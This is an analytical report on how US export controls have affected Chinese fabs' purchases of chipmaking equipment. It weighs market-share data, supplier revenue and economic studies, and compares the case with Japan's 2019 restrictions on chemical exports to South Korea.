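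Lithography accounts for much of the gap between Chinese toolmakers' share of spending and their share of machines. Suppose a fab buys one foreign scanner for $50 million and 19 other machines at $5 million each, seven of them Chinese. Chinese toolmakers have supplied seven of the 20 machines, or 35 percent, but received $35 million of the $145 million spent, or 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but the resulting shares are close to both JW Insights figures. Foreign machines that a fab has bought but left in a warehouse widen the gap further, because they count as purchases but not as installed machines.

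The 35 percent figure is much more plausible as a share of the tools installed during 2025 than as a share of all the equipment in Chinese fabs, which is how 이 describes it. 이 reports that the share was 25 percent a year earlier, and the total stock of machines can hardly change that fast. If fabs have 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, and add 20 more in a year, then 17 of the 20 must be Chinese for the share to reach 35 percent. That is implausible for a year in which China imported a record amount of equipment. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives the same two percentages but describes them as shares of tools installed in China "in 2025", which could mean machines that went in during that year. If so, about a third of new machines are Chinese, and the share of all machines in use is lower.

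None of these estimates measures qualifications directly. Installed machines come closest, because a fab doesn't normally give floor space to a machine it doesn't intend to run, but the count doesn't distinguish machines on trial from those in the process of record. Purchases by value give too much weight to scanners, which no Chinese company could have supplied anyway, and tenders record a decision made before testing.

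Figures for single types of machine need the same care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* puts the domestic share in lithography at around 18 percent, about 35 times the 0.5 percent implied by CSET's data. The higher figure doesn't show that Chinese fabs can do without ASML, because it probably counts machines rather than their value and includes cheap ones for packaging and older chips.

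The growth in Chinese toolmakers' market share is clearer than its exact size. Six of them, including Naura and AMEC, had 1.2 percent of the world market in 2021, 5.6 percent in 2024 and 6.5 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St. The article puts that market at $41.4 billion, which must be a mistake, since Naura alone took in about $4 billion in nine months. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts it at $136.2 billion. If China buys 37 percent of the world's equipment, 6.5 percent of world sales equals about 18 percent of the Chinese market. That is nearly double Allen's figure for 2023, even though it covers only six companies.

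### How foreign sales can rise while their share falls

Yole Group estimates that China's equipment market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers had 6 percent of that market in 2021 (the House committee's figure for 2020) and 23 percent in 2025, foreign toolmakers' sales would have risen from $28.2 billion to $36.0 billion while their share fell by 17 points. Record sales in China, which supporters of the controls often cite, can therefore coincide with a serious loss of customers.

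Toolmakers report a different percentage, China's share of their revenue, which depends as much on customers in Taiwan and South Korea as on those in China.

| Company | Period | Revenue from China | China's share of the company's revenue | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Quarter to July 2026 | $2.51 billion | 28% | $2.55 billion, 35% |
| Lam Research | Quarter to September 2026 | $2.89 billion | 35% | $2.28 billion, 43% |
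| KLA | Fiscal 2025 | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |
| ASML | 2025 | – | 33% of machine sales | 41% |

Lam's Chinese sales rose by 27 percent in a year, but China's share of its revenue fell because sales elsewhere rose by more than three-quarters. The share figures come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026), and the older revenue figures come from OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that China's share of that company's revenue also fell. Its Chinese sales were flat, while its revenue elsewhere grew by 39 percent as chipmakers built capacity for AI.

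A fall in China's share of a toolmaker's revenue does not necessarily mean that the company has lost customers there. Chinese fabs have few domestic alternatives to KLA's inspection and measurement machines, and an analyst quoted in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war* (Lim, 2025) said that Chinese foundries "will do anything to acquire metrology tools". Yet China's share of KLA's revenue fell by ten percentage points in fiscal 2025, compared with seven at Applied Materials and eight at Lam, which both face much stronger Chinese competitors.

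Legal bans explain part of the weakness at Applied Materials. Its finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that US restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10 percent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025. In November 2025, according to TrendForce, the company expected Chinese spending on equipment to fall in 2026. Its outlook had improved by August 2026, when Hill said in prepared remarks for the *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue from China would rise that year, led by 28 nm lines, where the company has "strong technology differentiation and share".

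Those are mature lines, for which American companies are mostly still allowed to sell tools and where Chinese toolmakers are supposed to be strongest. As a finance chief talking to investors, Hill had reason to sound confident, but sales results could soon prove the forecast wrong. If it holds, Chinese fabs are still choosing American machines in large numbers for new mature lines, eight years after the ZTE cutoff. Applied Materials could still be losing share there if spending on tools for those lines is growing faster than its sales.

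Applied Materials spent $1.10 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier. That rise doesn't support the industry's warning that losing Chinese revenue would starve American research of funds. But demand for AI chips has paid for the spending, so the warning might prove more accurate in a slump.

Customs data are a poor guide to American toolmakers' sales in China because many of their machines are shipped from other countries. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But the three big American toolmakers had about $19 billion of revenue from China in their 2025 financial years. They build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese imports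 of equipment from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025. Allen found that the companies' Chinese equipment sales were 1.6 times direct US exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that the companies first moved shipments abroad to legally avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Later, some Chinese customers began to insist that the equipment they bought from American companies be shipped from outside the United States.

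### Stockpiling

A fab that expects a ban can buy next year's foreign machines this year. This makes the domestic share fall this year and rise the next, even if the fab's engineers have not approved or rejected anything new.

Stockpiling foreign machines can make the domestic share of purchases rise from one year to the next even if fabs buy no more Chinese machines. Suppose a group of fabs plans to buy 80 foreign and 20 Chinese machines every year but, fearing new controls, brings forward 40 of next year's foreign orders. In the first year it buys 120 foreign machines and 20 Chinese ones, a domestic share of 14 percent. In the second it buys 40 foreign and 20 Chinese, a share of 33 percent. The fabs bought as many of each over the two years as they had planned, but someone who saw only those two years would conclude that domestic machines had made a breakthrough.

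Lam's quarterly revenue from China fell from $1.53 billion in the quarter before the October 2022 rule to $0.83 billion in the quarter to June 2023. It then doubled to $1.69 billion in the next quarter, as Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own controls. Toolmakers later confirmed that customers had been buying ahead. According to Allen, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they had. A Lam executive described "inventory stocking" the following month.

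Stockpiling probably made Chinese toolmakers look weaker in 2023 than they were, which would exaggerate their rise since then. Lim reported that China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 45 to 31 percent in the year to early 2025, and some of that drop was a return to normal. But stockpiling is a weaker explanation for 2025. If fabs had been using up their stockpiles, imports should have fallen, but Silverado found that they reached a record. Chinese toolmakers gained share while foreign toolmakers were also shipping more than ever. However, the record imports may reflect a second round of stockpiling, since the affiliates rule and its suspension both came that autumn.

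### What Dutch and Japanese toolmakers gained

Third-country suppliers increased their sales to China. Allen found that revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing machines. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to Nikkei data quoted by Tom's Hardware. Imports from both countries kept growing in 2025, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, another summary of Nikkei's work.

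It is harder to say how much of this came from American companies. Most of the Dutch sales are ASML's scanners, which no American company makes. Allen found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue also grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. All of them were selling into the same construction boom.

Tokyo Electron competes more directly with Applied Materials and Lam. It got more than 40 percent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2025, compared with 30 percent at Applied Materials and 34 percent at Lam. The House committee's data on restricted Chinese companies suggest that some of this business used to go to American companies.

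But Japanese companies lost world market share in both deposition and dry etch between 2019 and 2024. In deposition they lost about 5.5 points, roughly what Chinese companies gained, while the American share held steady. In dry etch every country except China lost share, and the United States lost 4 points. American companies lost 7 points in polishing, but the gain went to Hwatsing, a Chinese company. If Chinese fabs replaced American etchers and deposition machines with Japanese ones on a large scale, Japanese companies must have lost at least as much business elsewhere.

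Both accounts could be true if third-country suppliers benefit for only a few years. A fab that loses access to an American machine would buy a Japanese one because it works at once, then switch to a Chinese one when it is good enough. The companies' forecasts are compatible with this. Tokyo Electron's finance chief expected China's share of revenue to fall to around 35 percent in the following financial year, and ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue. As with KLA, faster growth elsewhere may account for much of the fall. 이 reports that South Korean toolmakers also see their Chinese sales under threat, and the United States has never shut them out of the mature lines where Chinese rivals are gaining.

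### Growth and price wars among Chinese toolmakers

Allen's data, which run to 2024, show that Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls. Later results continue the pattern. AMEC's revenue rose by 36.6 percent in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan. *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that this was more than five times its 2020 revenue, which works out at an average of at least 38 percent a year. Piotech's revenue was about 13 times its 2020 level. Naura took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020. In the first half of 2026, according to 이, most of eight leading Chinese toolmakers grew by between 13.8 and 69 percent. China Daily counts three Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest toolmakers in 2025, up from one in 2022.

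Companies' growth usually slows as they get bigger, so a steady growth rate does not show that the controls had no effect. AMEC added about 3.3 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, more than its entire revenue in 2020. To keep growing at the same rate, it needed far more new orders than before, and the controls may have helped it win them.

Allen's figures on research spending have a similar weakness. They cover the eight largest listed companies, including Naura, which got about 18 percent of its revenue from batteries and solar equipment. They leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts. Huawei has been a target of American controls for longer than almost any other Chinese company, so a response to them would most likely appear in its spending. The slowdown Allen found after 2021 might be smaller, or absent, if the data included Huawei.

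Growth has come with falling profitability. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after production costs, and companies have to pay for research out of it.

| Company | Gross margin in 2025 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| ACM Research | 44.4% | Down 5.7 points |
| Naura (first nine months) | 41.4% | Down 2.8 points |
| AMEC | 39.2% | Down 1.9 points |

These margins are healthy by most industries' standards, though well below Applied Materials' 50.3 percent for the quarter to July 2026. The pressure is clearer in operating margin and net income. ACM's operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, fell from 19.3 to 12.1 percent. Piotech's net income fell by 27 percent in the first half of 2025 even though its sales rose sharply, because it had high costs for new products that customers were still testing. Piotech was therefore paying part of the cost of qualification,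 which makes it cheaper for a fab to switch.

Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames the falling margins on Chinese toolmakers undercutting each other at fabs that used to buy foreign machines. Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* cites the head of a Chinese equipment association, who said that around ten companies are developing lithography machines and that other equipment areas often have more than ten or even twenty.

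This crowding weakens the toolmakers' third claim, that volume makes the substitutes better. A company learns about its own machine from the production wafers it processes, and ten companies with similar machines have to divide those wafers among them. Under the learning formula used earlier, each doubling of wafers removes 20 percent of the yield penalty, so a company with a tenth of the wafers has about twice the penalty of one that has them all. China's world share is highest in polishing, where one Chinese company has made almost all the gains.

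Competition also lets a fab test several Chinese machines and keep the best, and their low prices would give it a reason to buy them even if the controls ended. Mergers may eventually solve the problem of experience being scattered across companies. Yin Zhiyao, AMEC's chairman, calls consolidation inevitable, and the equipment association expects the "growing pain" to last another three to five years. So far the buyers have mostly acquired makers of other types of machine. Naura took control of Kingsemi, which makes machines for coating wafers and developing the printed pattern, and AMEC, which makes etching machines, bought control of Sizone, which makes polishing machines. Deals like these give a company more to sell to each fab, but they don't combine experience with the same type of machine.

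### The missing comparison

Chinese toolmakers' published share of purchases in 2025 was 23 percent, in a $46.7 billion market. If their share would have reached 20 percent without any controls, the controls added 3 points, worth about $1.4 billion a year. If it would have reached only 10 percent, the controls added 13 points, or $6.1 billion. A longer or more detailed series of market share figures would not help to choose between these two estimates.

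Comparing the years before and after a control doesn't help much, because too much else changed. Officials began to enforce quotas, memory prices rose and the state put more money into toolmakers. 이 adds a cause unrelated to any government's policy on China: a worldwide shortage of equipment, which has sent Chinese fabs to domestic suppliers. Applied Materials plans to be able to double its output by 2028 to meet demand. A fab that can't get an American etcher this year because chipmakers in other countries have ordered them all may buy from AMEC, and sales figures can't distinguish that order from one caused by export controls.

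Measuring the effect of export controls requires a comparison group of buyers or machines that resembles China's but faced no controls. Testing machines are one candidate. Chinese companies gained a lot of market share there up to 2024, which suggests that they could have done well in other simple machines without the controls. In 2025, however, they lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment while gaining in etching and deposition. That would support the toolmakers' claim that controls weaken their hold on Chinese customers, but the AI boom may have increased foreign demand for testing equipment faster than Chinese companies could increase their sales at home.

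South Korea is another possible comparison. Its chipmakers can buy American machines freely for their domestic fabs, and it has its own toolmakers. Korean machines have stayed at around 20 percent of those installed in Korean fabs, according to 이, while the equivalent share in China rose from 25 to 35 percent in a single year. But Korean chipmakers are also free of China's 50 percent rule, and they compete at the leading edge, where a weak machine does the most harm. The gap between the two countries therefore reflects Chinese quotas and China's many mature lines as well as the controls.

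## Studies that try to isolate the effect of controls

Several teams of economists have used comparison groups to study export controls, mostly in studies that cover many industries at once. They usually use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group affected by a policy and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group.

Suppose the government restricts sales to some Chinese fabs but not others. Over two years, Chinese toolmakers' share of etcher purchases rises from 10 to 30 percent at the restricted fabs and from 12 to 24 percent at the unrestricted ones. The estimated effect of the restriction is the 20-point rise minus the 12-point rise, or 8 points. Subtracting the 12 points is meant to account for changes that affected both groups, such as better Chinese machines. The groups can start from different levels, but the estimate is right only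 if their shares would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the shares moved in parallel in earlier years.

If, as the toolmakers argue, the unrestricted fabs also bought Chinese etchers because they feared being restricted next, then the restrictions also caused some of the 12 points, and the estimate of 8 is too low. Comparing restricted with unrestricted Chinese firms measures only the extra effect of being restricted and misses the effect of any fear that both groups share.

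### Customers the law did not cover

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, does find effects beyond the restricted firms. It followed American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two smaller lists, and compared each with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customers.

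After a customer was listed, the affected suppliers' relationships with unlisted Chinese customers ended 50 to 75 percent more often than expected. New relationships with Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68 percent. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. This is the best statistical evidence that American companies lose business the law still allows because of controls.

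The study doesn't show whether suppliers or customers ended the relationships. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers pulled back, because an unlisted customer might resell goods to a listed one or be listed itself. Toolmakers say the customers leave. The researchers' database records only that a relationship ended, which is consistent with both explanations. The database also draws on company filings, press releases and news, so a supplier that stopped mentioning its Chinese customers could appear to have lost them.

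Affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent relative to what overall market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and about $130 billion across 156 companies. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent, compared with similar firms. The revenue and workforce estimates leave out 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer had hurt the supplier's shares more than the first one. Leaving these cases out favours larger effects, although the researchers report similar but less precise results when they include every case.

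The average loss among these suppliers, which span many industries, may be a poor guide to toolmakers' losses. Only about 9 percent of the affected companies' customers were Chinese, while the five largest toolmakers got 39 percent of their revenue from China in 2024.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that, compared with unlisted Chinese firms, listed ones lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Worldwide revenue rose at companies outside the United States that already supplied listed firms, especially those in countries allied with the United States, but some of the growth may have come from other customers. The researchers' main example, ASML, is a poor one because no American company makes the scanners that ASML sold.

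### Exports of chipmaking equipment

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates separate effects for chipmaking equipment. It uses data on monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. American controls on sales to all of China covered five of the paper's 17 equipment product codes.

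The researchers compared exports of the controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. Making both comparisons at once removes the effects of a worldwide slump in demand for a type of machine and a general rise in Chinese demand for chip-related goods.

| Exporter | Estimated change in exports of controlled equipment to China |
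|---|---|
| United States | No significant change |
| All third countries together | Up 66% |
| European Union | Up 139% |
| Singapore | Up 94% |
| Japan | Up 65% |
| Taiwan | Down 38% |

The 66 percent increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. Some of that may be business that third-country suppliers took from American companies, but there are several reasons to doubt that they took close to the full amount.

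Part of the increase probably reflects Chinese demand. If China was building fabs quickly and needed these particular machines, the method would count the extra orders as an effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for the broader product group, the estimate fell to about 37 percent, which is still large and statistically significant but little more than half the original.

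The third-country exports also include some American companies' machines, because those built in Singapore count as Singapore's exports. This makes the US result hard to interpret too. The central estimate is a 19 percent rise in US exports, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5 percent fall to a 49 percent rise. The codes are broad enough to mix controlled machines with uncontrolled ones, so a rise in one could offset a fall in the other. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues reduced that problem by matching the controls to ten-digit export codes, but their data cover only 2017 to 2021, before the October 2022 rule.

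Japan's 65 percent is better evidence of orders that American companies may have lost, since most European exports of this equipment are ASML's scanners, though fabs were also buying in anticipation of Japan's own controls. Bonnet and colleagues link the October 2022 rule to a 28 percent increase in third-country exports, and its revision a year later to a 74 percent increase. They accept that fear of Dutch and Japanese restrictions probably contributed.

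American controls therefore probably shifted some orders to Japanese companies, but the study doesn't show how many. It also can't detect a switch to Chinese machines, because a machine that Naura sells to SMIC doesn't cross a border.

### What a listing does to the listed firm

Entity List designations seem to seriously damage the listed companies. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones in the same industries from 2012 to 2024. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Listed firms' revenue fell by 58 percent, their total assets by 36 percent and their workforce by 33 percent. Their solvency, or ability to meet their debts, did not change significantly.

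The estimate probably doesn't describe fabs. If fabs had shrunk by that much, they would have far less use for Chinese machines, and the House committee would have good evidence for its view that broad bans deprive Chinese toolmakers of customers. But only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list had enough financial data, and each needed at least three years of data after its listing. YMTC was listed in December 2022, and the data end in 2024, which leaves only two full years after its listing. It has since filled its first two factories almost to capacity and started a third.

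The three-year requirement also removes firms that soon closed, so the finding on solvency is unsurprising. The researchers report that the fall in revenue reached 82 percent after five years, but that figure comes only from firms listed before 2020.

Studies of listed firms' inventions disagree. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when adjusted for quality using how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners did not patent less, and on some measures patented more.

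*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, an early draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), found that listed firms filed more patents and spent more on research. Its sample was much smaller, with 46 companies that BIS listed while their shares traded on mainland Chinese exchanges. Its patent estimates compare companies within an industry without fully allowing for lasting differences between companies, a weakness that Cao and colleagues avoid. The listed companies filed about twice as many patents a year as the others on average, and some of that gap could be mistaken for an effect of the listing.

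The World Bank estimate is therefore more reliable for patents. The increase in research spending may still be real, since a firm that loses its American partners and suppliers may have to spend more on research and still produce fewer inventions.

### What happened to Chinese suppliers

The toolmakers' argument is mainly about the companies that sell to restricted fabs. Proof that listed buyers suffered does not refute the argument, because a ban can hurt a buyer such as YMTC while helping a supplier such as Naura.

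The most detailed evidence on suppliers comes from a much older rule. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain ordinary goods if the American exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. A draft of this "military catch-all" rule covered 77 product codes, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a government review, leaving 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products under any of the 59 remaining codes with firms that had imported only products under the 18 dropped codes.

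The dropped products make a better comparison than most because the government had also considered controlling them. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent at the affected firms, relative to the comparison firms. Imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries did not fill the gap. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, while their sales fell by 3.4 percent.

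However, officials chose which 18 products to exempt by considering how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The products they controlled were probably harder to replace from abroad, which gave importers more reason to invent alternatives themselves. This may also explain why third countries filled little of the gap after 2007 but sold China much more chipmaking equipment after 2022, when Tokyo Electron and ASML were already established there.

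The increase in patents persisted when the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar comparison firm, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of patents that examiners later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were simply filing copies of foreign inventions.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded too. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 percent, while their other applications did not rise significantly. Toolmakers would predict this pattern, but the percentage is large because the suppliers had filed so few applications before. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm each year, from about two a year for every hundred firms to about nine. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the study, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year.

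Another problem is that the researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, seven years after the rule. A firm that developed a good substitute and then won customers with it would be in the data, but one that tried and failed might not be. The results could therefore exaggerate how inventive the suppliers became.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied a more recent group, suppliers to firms on the Entity List. About a third made specialised equipment, a broad category in Chinese statistics that includes chipmaking machines. In the 11 trading days around the news that a customer had been added to the list, Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.5 percent more than expected, while American suppliers' shares fell 2.7 percent. Investors evidently thought Chinese companies would take some of the Americans' business.

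What followed is less clear. The draft's abstract reports that the suppliers increased their patenting, but the detailed results show a decline among direct suppliers. The authors suggest that these companies had less reason to innovate after losing their foreign competitors. The direct suppliers' research spending hardly changed, and their profits rose slightly, by about 0.4 percent of assets. Patents and research spending rose among other companies in the suppliers' industries, but those industries may have been growing for other reasons, including state support.

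If the decline among direct suppliers is real, it is weak evidence against the toolmakers' third claim, that volume makes the substitutes better, because a toolmaker can learn a great deal from production wafers without patenting anything. For example, an engineer who finds the gas pressure that stops an etcher from damaging the edge of a wafer may well keep it secret.

The World Bank paper gives the suppliers' side some further support. Chinese firms patented slightly more in fields that the listed firms' fields had built on, and less in fields that built on the listed firms' work. Cao and colleagues traced these links through patent citations rather than sales, so the firms that gained may not have sold anything to the listed ones.

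Together, the studies suggest that restricted buyers lose sales and access to American knowledge, and that they turn to Chinese suppliers, who gain business. It is much less certain whether those suppliers also improve faster. The 2007 study suggests they improve slightly faster, while the study of recent suppliers gives mixed evidence.

Chinese toolmakers can both gain and lose from export controls. Hwatsing had been gaining customers because of earlier controls when BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2024. It may now have losses from its own listing as well as gains from supplying other listed firms. A study that counted it only as a supplier would mix the two effects.

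### Research at American companies

American toolmakers also warn that losing Chinese revenue will reduce their research. The New York Fed study found no significant fall in capital spending, but it did not measure research spending. The job cuts could include researchers, but the data don't separate them from other staff.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that American suppliers' patents became less valuable and attracted fewer citations after their customers were listed. The fall in value may not mean that the inventions got worse, because the study estimates a patent's value from the movement in the company's share price when the patent is granted. If a company can no longer sell a new machine in China, investors will value the patent less even if the invention is just as good. Citations are a better guide to quality, though a company's newest patents have had little time to be cited.

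Bonnet and colleagues cite a study by Anwar and coauthors that also found harm to innovation among American suppliers. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, modelled what would happen if the controls led to a complete break with the Chinese market, and concluded that lower revenue could reduce American chip companies' research. That scenario is far more severe than the present controls, and the result depends on how much companies cut research when revenue falls.

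Applied Materials' rising research budget doesn't refute these findings, since the company might have spent even more with unrestricted access to China. A proper test would compare toolmakers that depended heavily on China with otherwise similar ones that did not. That comparison would be very hard to make because there are only three large American toolmakers, and they all depend heavily on China and are selling into the AI boom.

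### The data that could test the argument

None of the six main studies includes observations of a fab qualifying a machine, and most use data that end too early to show much about the controls introduced in 2022 and later.

| Study | Restriction | Data end | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 catch-all rule | 2013 | Imports, research spending, patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 2021 | Patents |
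| Crosignani and colleagues | Entity List and two smaller lists | 2022 for accounts, 2023 for relationships | Customers, share prices, revenue, jobs |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | 2023 | Share prices, research spending, patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2024 | Company accounts |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Controls on sales to all of China | August 2024 | Exports |

A direct test would need fabs' purchasing records for several years before and after a control. For each purchase, researchers would need to know the production step, the chip generation, whether the line was new, who bid, at what price and who won. They would also need to know whether the machine entered the fab's process of record, how long that took and whether the fab ordered more. Tenders could supply the purchase details, and Huatai's count of tenders from Chinese foundries suggests that enough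 results are available to begin. The information on what happened after each purchase is in the records of fabs and toolmakers.

With such records, researchers could compare different steps at the same fab. American companies lead in etching, while Japanese companies used to dominate cleaning in China. If only the United States imposed a control, a fab worried about American supply should replace American etchers faster than before, while its rate of replacing cleaning machines should change less. The fab's budget and its managers' attitude to risk would be the same for both. The 50 percent rule would still complicate the comparison, because fabs may meet it by buying Chinese cleaning machines.

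The ownership threshold in the affiliates rule could provide another test. Under the rule, a company that is 51 percent owned by listed entities faces restrictions that one at 49 percent does not, although the two may otherwise be much alike. The rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to change many purchases. If it comes back into force after its suspension, researchers could compare what companies just above and just below the threshold buy. Few chipmakers may be that close to it, however, and some owners might sell a small stake to get under it. Companies at 49 percent might also fear that Washington would lower the threshold, in which case the comparison would again understate the effect of fear.

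Toolmakers could help by releasing their records of bids won and lost in China, including bids to fabs they could legally supply. The Commerce Department survey that Reinsch and colleagues proposed would collect some of this information. The records would show which American machines lost to Chinese ones, at what price difference and for what kind of production line. They still wouldn't show what a fab would have chosen without the controls. But if American companies began losing bids they used to win at the same price difference, and mainly where a cut-off seemed most likely, fear of a cut-off would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

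## What buyers did after other export controls were lifted

Chinese fabs have not yet had a lasting chance to return to American machines, but buyers of other restricted goods have regained access. The most similar case also comes from chipmaking.

### Three chemicals for South Korean fabs

In July 2019 Japan began to require a licence for every shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. Japan said that South Korea had handled sensitive goods carelessly. But shortly before, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour, and Shinzo Abe, the prime minister who imposed the restrictions, later wrote in a memoir that they were linked to the ruling. Japan agreed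 to lift them in March 2023, after South Korea offered its own way of compensating the victims. The announcement by Japan's trade ministry (METI), *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), instead gives a review of South Korea's export controls as the reason.

| Material | South Korean imports from Japan, 2018 | Japan's share of imports, 2018 | Japan's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
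| Hydrogen fluoride | $73 million | 32% | About 10% in 2020–22, over 20% in 2023 |
| Photoresist | $398 million | 88% | 70–80% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | $37 million | 21% | About 90% |

The 2018 figures come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024). The later shares come from the Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, as cited in Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. The two sets don't match exactly. The 21 percent for polyimide is a share of a broad customs category, and Japan's share of fluorinated polyimide was above 90 percent both before and after the restrictions. For hydrogen fluoride, the Asahi put Japan's 2018 share at more than 40 percent. Both sources show that Japan lost most of its hydrogen fluoride business and little of the rest.

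Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each material to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of related chemicals. By that comparison, hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 percent in the quarter when the restrictions began. South Korea had been buying about $18 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan each quarter, so a fall of that size would leave about $0.6 million. These exports were still well below normal in 2021, when the data end. South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because it bought more from Taiwan and the United States.

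The materials fared differently partly because Japan treated them differently. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*, Japan soon approved shipments of photoresist and polyimide but held up liquid hydrogen fluoride for months with demands for paperwork. Morita Chemical, which sent more than 90 percent of its exports to South Korea, could not ship any hydrogen fluoride there for six months, and its annual profit fell by 90 percent. South Korean chipmakers only feared losing the other two materials, but they had lost access to hydrogen fluoride, so they turned to Taiwan at first and then increasingly to South Korean producers such as Soulbrain. Hydrogen fluoride is also easier than photoresist for a new supplier to make, because it is a simple compound whose quality depends mostly on purity. A photoresist is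 a secret mixture that its maker adjusts to suit a particular lithography step.

The photoresist restrictions were also narrow, covering only photoresist for EUV lithography. This made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight, but a larger share by value because it cost around $4,000 a kilogram. Samsung replaced some of this supply with photoresist from Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5 percent, which would take them from about $1 million a quarter to about $10 million. They call this a successful substitution, but the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, so the switch changed the country Samsung bought from more than the company.

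American toolmakers have similarly shipped to China from Singapore and Malaysia. Japan's restrictions did not cover JSR's Belgian plant, but the US foreign direct product rule lets Washington stop many shipments from Southeast Asia.

### How much of the hydrogen fluoride business came back

Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports roughly doubled in 2023, the year the restrictions ended. Japan had lost about 30 percentage points and regained about 10, according to the Asahi. But a Morita official doubted that the company's exports to South Korea would return to their old level, and said it hoped to sell more in the United States.

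That recovery is hard to judge because the 2023 figure covers only about nine months of easier trade, which is hardly enough time for a cautious fab to change suppliers. Import shares also leave out what South Korean companies make at home. According to Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, South Korea now makes a significant part of its own hydrogen fluoride, so Japan's share of everything the fabs use must be smaller than its share of imports. But some Japanese materials companies have built plants in South Korea, and sales from those plants don't count as imports, so a fall in Japan's exports can overstate what Japanese companies lost.

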